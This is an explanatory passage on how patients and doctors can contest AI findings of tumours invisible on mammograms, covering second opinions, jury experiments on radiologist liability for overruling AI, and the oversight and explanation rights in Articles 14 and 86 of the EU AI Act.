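When an AI reports a tumour that people cannot see on a mammogram, the key inputs are the hardest information to provide usefully. The true answer may be "your mammogram", perhaps with a square drawn on it, which the patient cannot judge. Accuracy figures help more, especially if they come from women whose mammograms also looked normal. The most useful information may be what would lead to a new decision, because it can point to a further test. For example, a doctor might explain how a clear MRI scan would change the doctor's advice.

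### Asking for a second opinion

Holm (2024) lists effective contestation, a second opinion and care without AI among patients' rights. A second opinion provides a new judgement, which information alone does not. It can work well if the first radiologist misread something visible.

If an AI reports a tumour that people cannot see, another radiologist will probably call the mammogram normal whether the AI is right or wrong. Suppose a flagged woman has a 20% chance of cancer, and a second radiologist would call such images normal for 95% of women with cancer and 98% of women without it. A normal reading would lower her chance of cancer only to 19.5%, but she could easily take it as proof that the AI was wrong.

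The second radiologist can still notice an old scar at the marked spot or order a different scan. She can also ask for the information on Ploug and Holm's list, and she can interpret it better than the patient can.

### Whether fear of lawsuits discourages overruling

Doctors contest AI findings whenever they overrule them, and they may face a lawsuit if the AI was right. Michael Bernstein and colleagues studied how jurors might respond in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They asked 1,334 US adults to judge a radiologist whom a patient was suing for missing a brain bleed or lung cancer. The table gives the share who sided with the patient:

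| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Participants judged the radiologist more harshly when the AI had found what she missed. They tended to be more lenient if they also learned about the AI's error rate.

In a 2021 experiment, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked roughly 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor's choice of drug dose. When the AI recommended standard care, doctors who accepted its advice faced less risk of liability than those who rejected it. When the AI recommended unusual care, rejecting its advice did not similarly reduce the risk.

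Both experiments concerned patients who had come to harm. Juries never hear the cases in which a radiologist correctly overrules an AI flag and spares a healthy woman further tests. If the chance of a lawsuit and the damages stayed the same, the rise from 65.2% to 78.7% would increase the expected cost of dismissing a correctly flagged lung cancer by about a fifth. Radiologists therefore have a reason to recall patients they believe are healthy, although readers in the NHS arbitration study were usually right to overrule AI flags.

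These experiments do not show how often radiologists act on that incentive. In Germany's PRAIM study, radiologists rejected more than half of the AI alerts in live screening, so any fear of lawsuits did not stop them from overruling the software. But German civil courts do not use juries, and the radiologists might have rejected more alerts without any legal risk. Hospitals could reduce the incentive by recording why a radiologist dismissed an alert, along with the system's false-alarm rate. A jury could then judge the decision by what the radiologist knew at the time.

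### Articles 14 and 86 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and override it. For face searches and other remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate.

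AI for medical imaging usually counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act because it is a regulated medical device or part of one. Article 14 should therefore ensure that a radiologist can override the software, but it does not give her a way to know when a finding she cannot see is wrong.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives affected people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include face searches and police tools for judging whether evidence is reliable. A police deepfake detector could count as one of these evidence tools. Article 86 does not give people a right to error rates, a new test or a new decision.

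AI for medical imaging generally falls outside Article 86 because it is classed as high-risk under the medical-device rules, not Annex III. The annex does include systems for triaging emergency patients, so software that decides whose scan comes first might be covered.

In July 2026, National Law Review reported that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 therefore applies from the same dates. Article 86 is in a separate chapter, which generally applies from 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, so people may be unable to use it until the rules defining those systems apply in December 2027.

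Patients may have to rely on the EU's data-protection law instead. Ploug and Holm base their account partly on its Article 22, which includes a right to contest automated decisions. That right generally applies only when no person is meaningfully involved in the decision, so it may not help a patient whose radiologist reviewed the AI's finding but could not see what it had detected.
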